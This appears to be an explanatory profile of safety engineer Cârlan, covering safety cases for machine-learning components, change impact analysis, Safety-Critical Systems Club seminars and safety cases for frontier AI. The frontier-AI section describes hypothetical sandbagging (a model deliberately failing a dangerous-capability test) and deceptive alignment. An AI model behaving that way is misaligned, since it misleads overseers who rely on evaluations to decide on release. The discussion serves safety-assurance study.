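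fortiss' *Artificial intelligence* reports that fortiss led the development of VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a German technical rule that uses the idea of the blueprint. ISO has since issued a specification on safety and AI for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, which sets out a safety lifecycle for AI components, including their data. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies it to a traffic-sign detector, which must correctly detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of camera frames.

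### When the operating conditions change

In December 2022, Cârlan combined her work on machine learning and change impact analysis in *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components*, written with Gauerhof, Gallina, and Simon Burton of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems. The paper considers what happens to a safety case when there is a change in a component's input space, the range of situations from which it receives data. This space grows, for example, when a company that has approved a car for daylight wants it to drive at dusk as well, or when engineers discover a dangerous situation they had not considered.

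Their method is semi-automated and focuses on arguments that the data used to develop the component are sufficient. It analyses, qualitatively and quantitatively, how the change affects other safety work products, such as datasets and performance requirements, and then recommends ways for safety engineers to deal with the effects. Cârlan and colleagues built it into FASTEN, the platform underlying her earlier tool for checkable safety cases, and demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector.

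A hypothetical example shows why quantitative analysis matters. A company claims in its safety case that a detector misses at most 5% of pedestrians in every kind of light. In the daylight test images, the detector misses 60 of 2,000 pedestrians, or 3%. The company then adds dusk to the operating conditions. A qualitative analysis would identify the claims, requirements and datasets that refer to lighting. A quantitative analysis might show that the test data contain only 100 pedestrians at dusk, and that the detector misses 12 of them. The detector then fails the requirement at dusk, but a safety case based on the overall rate would look sound, because that rate is still only 3.4% (72 of 2,100). The engineers could collect more dusk images and retrain the detector, or restrict the car to daylight.

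The method addresses two of the gaps Cârlan found in her 2021 review: measuring the size of a change's impact, and handling changes in contextual assumptions, such as the assumption that a car drives only by day. It also suits machine learning, where engineers cannot trace a requirement to lines of code. Gauerhof's thesis proposes explicit links between requirements, data and test results instead.

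Another group published a related approach a few months earlier, in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022). They tag the safety argument and express each piece of evidence as a metric or a logical formula, so that a query can find the evidence a change has invalidated. Their example is a camera-based emergency braking system. With either approach, the software can find only the connections that engineers have recorded.

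Neither approach solves the problem of retraining. If the engineers retrain the detector on dusk images, its behaviour by day may change too. The old daylight results came from the earlier version, so the engineers have to repeat those tests even though daylight conditions haven't changed. Cârlan and colleagues' method also needs a usable description of the input space, which is feasible for a camera at a road junction but much harder for a general-purpose model that accepts almost any text.

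## Industry, the Safety-Critical Systems Club and frontier AI, 2022 to 2026

Cârlan left fortiss in 2022, according to The Org, and joined Edge Case Research, a company that works on the safety of autonomous vehicles. By May 2024 she was both a system safety engineer and Director of Safety Products there. The SCSC Newsletter reported that, as an engineer, she helped commercial clients in the car industry assure the safety of their vehicles. As director, she was responsible for the Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework, the nLoop platform and a set of templates for safety work products. The templates followed standards such as ISO 26262, SOTIF and MIL-STD 882, the American military standard for system safety. She also took part in publicly funded research on trustworthy AI.

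Templates can require less work from a company than her checkable safety cases, because an engineer can fill them in as ordinary text. However, software cannot easily check the result.

Cârlan told the newsletter that she was proudest of having transferred part of her research to industry projects, but she did not say which part. The Org similarly describes her job as leading research and bringing the results into customers' projects. It is therefore unclear whether any client used her methods for automated change impact analysis, which would have been a harder test than the examples in her papers.

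In the same interview she called for more courses on system safety engineering at German universities, and for more contact between AI experts, safety engineers, security engineers and people who work on ethics. She thought the field would soon need experts in both AI and safety engineering. KI Absicherung had bridged the gap between the two fields by giving each developer a "safety buddy". When the newsletter asked what she would like to learn, Cârlan said she had to learn more about AI, although she had been publishing on machine learning for nearly four years by then.

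She also wanted companies to stop treating safety "as an afterthought". Her 2015 work with Voss, Schätz and Kelly had attempted something similar by using the safety case to generate part of the design. Asked whether AI was a positive revolution or would doom everyone, she replied that "we just need to wait and see". The question was half a joke, so it would be a mistake to read a position on AI risk into her reply, though it is an odd answer from someone whose profession argues for safety before release.

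### The Safety-Critical Systems Club

By May 2024 Cârlan had also joined the steering group of the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club, which publishes the GSN standard. Kelly, her former co-author, was the club's managing director from 2016 to 2019. The steering group has no written constitution, and the club says in *SCSC Steering Group* that the group's decisions count as advice to the operations team. Members can influence what the club discusses but have little formal power.

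Cârlan persuaded the club to hold its first seminar outside the UK. She and Mike Parsons, the managing director, hosted "Safe Autonomous Transport – the Good, the Bad and the Ugly" in Munich on 28 November 2024. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025) credits the idea to Cârlan, who felt that an event in Germany would suit people who could not normally travel to Britain. She arranged the speakers and helped to choose the venue. Thirty-two people attended in person and two online. Two of the speakers, Simon Burton and Henrik Putzer, had written papers on machine learning with her.

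Several talks dealt with problems from her own research. Mario Trapp of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems said that Tesla issues about 40 software releases a year, while the car industry typically needs 14 days to recertify a change. At one release every nine days, a new version would be due before engineers had recertified the last one. Trapp suggested collecting small pieces of missing evidence from vehicles in the field. He also wanted systems to assess the risk of their current situation as they run, whereas engineers traditionally assume the worst outcome of each hazard. A car could then drive faster on an empty road than near a school. However, the software that assesses the risk would itself be safety-critical and need its own safety argument.

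Torben Stolte described how Volkswagen uses GSN to argue that its driverless shuttles and delivery vehicles are safe. He said that nobody can prove their safety statistically before deployment, because the relevant events are so rare that the vehicles would have to drive billions of miles. The reasoning is the same as for the 300 pedestrians in the previous section. To show with 95% confidence that its vehicles have fewer than one fatal crash per 500 million miles, a company must drive them about 1.5 billion miles without a fatal crash. If the software changes every nine days, the engineers must also argue that miles driven with earlier versions still count. Volkswagen instead combines several indicators of safety, including good design before launch, and relies more on statistics from operation after launch.

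Stolte added that general argument patterns are hard to define because the topics are so diverse, and that an argument has to fit the organisation that makes it. This is a practical objection to reusable patterns, which Cârlan had been publishing since 2016. It probably applies less to a narrow pattern, such as hers for showing that a trained component meets its requirements, than to a template for a whole vehicle.

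Levi Lúcio and Christoph Neuböck of Airbus spoke about an autonomous aircraft programme in which more than 300 people work with shared system models. Some staff were reluctant to give up familiar processes, the programme still had to produce documents, and the team wrote some of its own software tools. Checkable safety cases depend on shared models of this kind, and if Airbus found it difficult to adopt them, smaller companies will too.

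In his talk, Alex Haag, whose company Futurail is developing driverless regional trains, asked how safe such a train has to be. A company could compare the train with a human driver, but railways don't record the accidents that drivers avoid. Futurail used accident data for south-west France and some assumptions to estimate that drivers avoid 30% of accidents in difficult situations, typically at night or on curves. Haag suggested that an AI system that detects 90% of obstacles might therefore be acceptable.

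These two percentages measure different things, because a train can detect a fallen tree and still be unable to stop in time. If it could stop in only a third of the cases where it detected an obstacle, it would avoid 0.9 × ⅓ = 30% of accidents, the same as the human driver. A safety case that used this comparison would also need evidence about braking distances and how far ahead the system can detect obstacles.

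Cârlan and Parsons hosted a second Munich seminar on 4 December 2025. Rivett (2026) reported in *Seminar* that its subject was rail safety but many of the talks were about AI and machine learning. According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *New Developments in Rail Safety Systems*, Carsten Thomas, Cârlan's co-author on the safety case for factory robots, presented work with Philipp Jaß on finding the track in camera images. They run three different neural networks and combine the results, in one version by a majority vote on each pixel. Low combined confidence can reveal an error that would go unnoticed with a single network. The vote protects less against an image that misleads all three networks in the same way.

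At the same event, Lennart Kilian of Siemens Mobility described a project on obstacle detection for regional trains. Its risk analysis used the probability that the detector fails when the train needs it, which proved controversial. The abstract does not explain why, but this probability has the same weakness as Putzer and Wozniak's λ_AI, because it depends on what the train meets along the line.

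### Safety cases for frontier AI

Cârlan is an author of *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, which moved her work from vehicles to the most capable general-purpose AI models. This account was written without consulting the paper's text, so it does not describe the paper's proposal and uses other work to explain the debate.

Some people at the first Munich seminar were already discussing such models. Burton, who leads the ISO working group on safety and AI for road vehicles, argued that the more complex a system becomes, the harder it is to make definitive statements about its safety. His examples included proposals to use large language models for driving. He asked whether a program that simply guesses the next word belongs in a safety system at all, or whether engineers should use it only with other methods.

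Developers of frontier AI have a broader problem, because they release one model for many uses. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argued that as these systems become more capable, it becomes more important for developers to explain why the systems are safe enough. They proposed safety cases, already used in aviation and nuclear power, as one way to do so. Companies could adopt them voluntarily, or governments could make them part of regulation. They also discussed what still had to happen before safety cases could substantially inform decisions.

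Suppose a company wants to release a chat model, and one hazard is that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company claims that the model lacks the necessary knowledge because it failed most of the expert questions in a test. This assumes that the model answered as well as it could. If it recognised the test and answered badly on purpose, it could have got the same result despite having the knowledge.

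Deceptive alignment is when a model behaves as its developers want during training and testing while pursuing a different goal. Engineers testing a brake circuit do not have to consider this possibility, and they can usually improve their evidence by making the test more realistic or repeating it more often. Repeating a test on a deceptive model may only produce more misleading results. Its developers would need another kind of evidence, perhaps from examining the model's internals, or safeguards that still work if the model is more capable than it appears.

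Changes after release can also make a test result out of date. Suppose the company's test correctly showed that the model lacked the knowledge. If the company then connects the model to a search engine, the model can look up that knowledge, so the test no longer supports the claim even though the network is unchanged. Cârlan, Gallina and Soima's 2021 review had found that existing methods did not handle changed contextual assumptions, and here an ordinary product update could cause such a change.

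AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, planned to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed at the time, with a focus on loss of control and autonomy. Developers can use such a sketch to see what evidence they would need and which experiments to start now, but they cannot use it to justify releasing a particular model, because the model does not exist yet.

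Some safety engineers thought that the writers of such sketches had paid too little attention to established practice. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) described limitations of the alignment community's current approach and offered lessons from safety assurance. Their case study, which drew on existing sketches, was a safety case about deceptive alignment and a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

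Habli and other York researchers had already proposed a wider scheme in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), where BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. It covers the whole system in which people use an AI model, including its social setting, and applies to narrow AI components as well as frontier models.

The call to learn from older industries is convincing on how to structure a safety argument. In the braking example, engineers start with a way someone could get hurt and work down to requirements and evidence. An argument that starts with a property of the model, such as "it does not deceive its users", can leave open who would be harmed if the claim were false, and what else would protect them. But the older industries have no ready-made test for a system that may behave differently when tested. A well-structured safety case would make that gap easier to see, but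 researchers would still have to fill it.

The setting that a safety case has to specify is also harder to define for a general-purpose model than for a car, because the developer cannot list every context in advance. The same model might summarise emails at one company and help engineers look for hazards at another, where an omission could lead to an injury. One solution is for the developer to argue for certain properties of the model, and for whoever builds it into a product to argue that the product is safe. As with the modular safety cases in Cârlan's early work, the combined argument holds only if each side's assumptions about the other are true.

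The Safety-Critical Systems Club scheduled its annual symposium for February 2026 in York. Its *SSS26 Programme* lists Cârlan as chair of a session where Feakins, Habli and Morgan were due to speak on assuring general-purpose AI in safety-critical settings. It also lists an hour-long session by Cârlan and Mark Sujan of the University of York on large language models in safety-critical domains, covering their qualification (showing that people can rely on a software tool for safety work), assurance and practical limits. Her own talk was about "safety factories", which would let companies deliver safety-critical systems in frequent small releases.

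### Present role and doctorate

The symposium programme, the newest dated evidence of Cârlan's employer, lists her affiliation as TÜV SÜD Rail GmbH, part of the German testing and certification group TÜV SÜD, but gives no job title. Her profile on the website of CAIN 2025, a conference for which she helped to select the posters, names Edge Case Research. She registered there on 21 November 2024, so she probably changed employers between that date and February 2026. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025) still listed her as a member of its steering group in May 2025, and she was on the team that organised the 2026 symposium.

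It is unclear whether she completed her doctorate. In May 2024 The SCSC Newsletter wrote that she had "previously" worked on a dissertation about developing and maintaining model-based safety cases, but did not mention a degree. The Org and her own website both describe the doctorate as in progress, but both pages are undated and list a former employer as her current one. No record of a finished thesis at the Technical University of Munich has been found.
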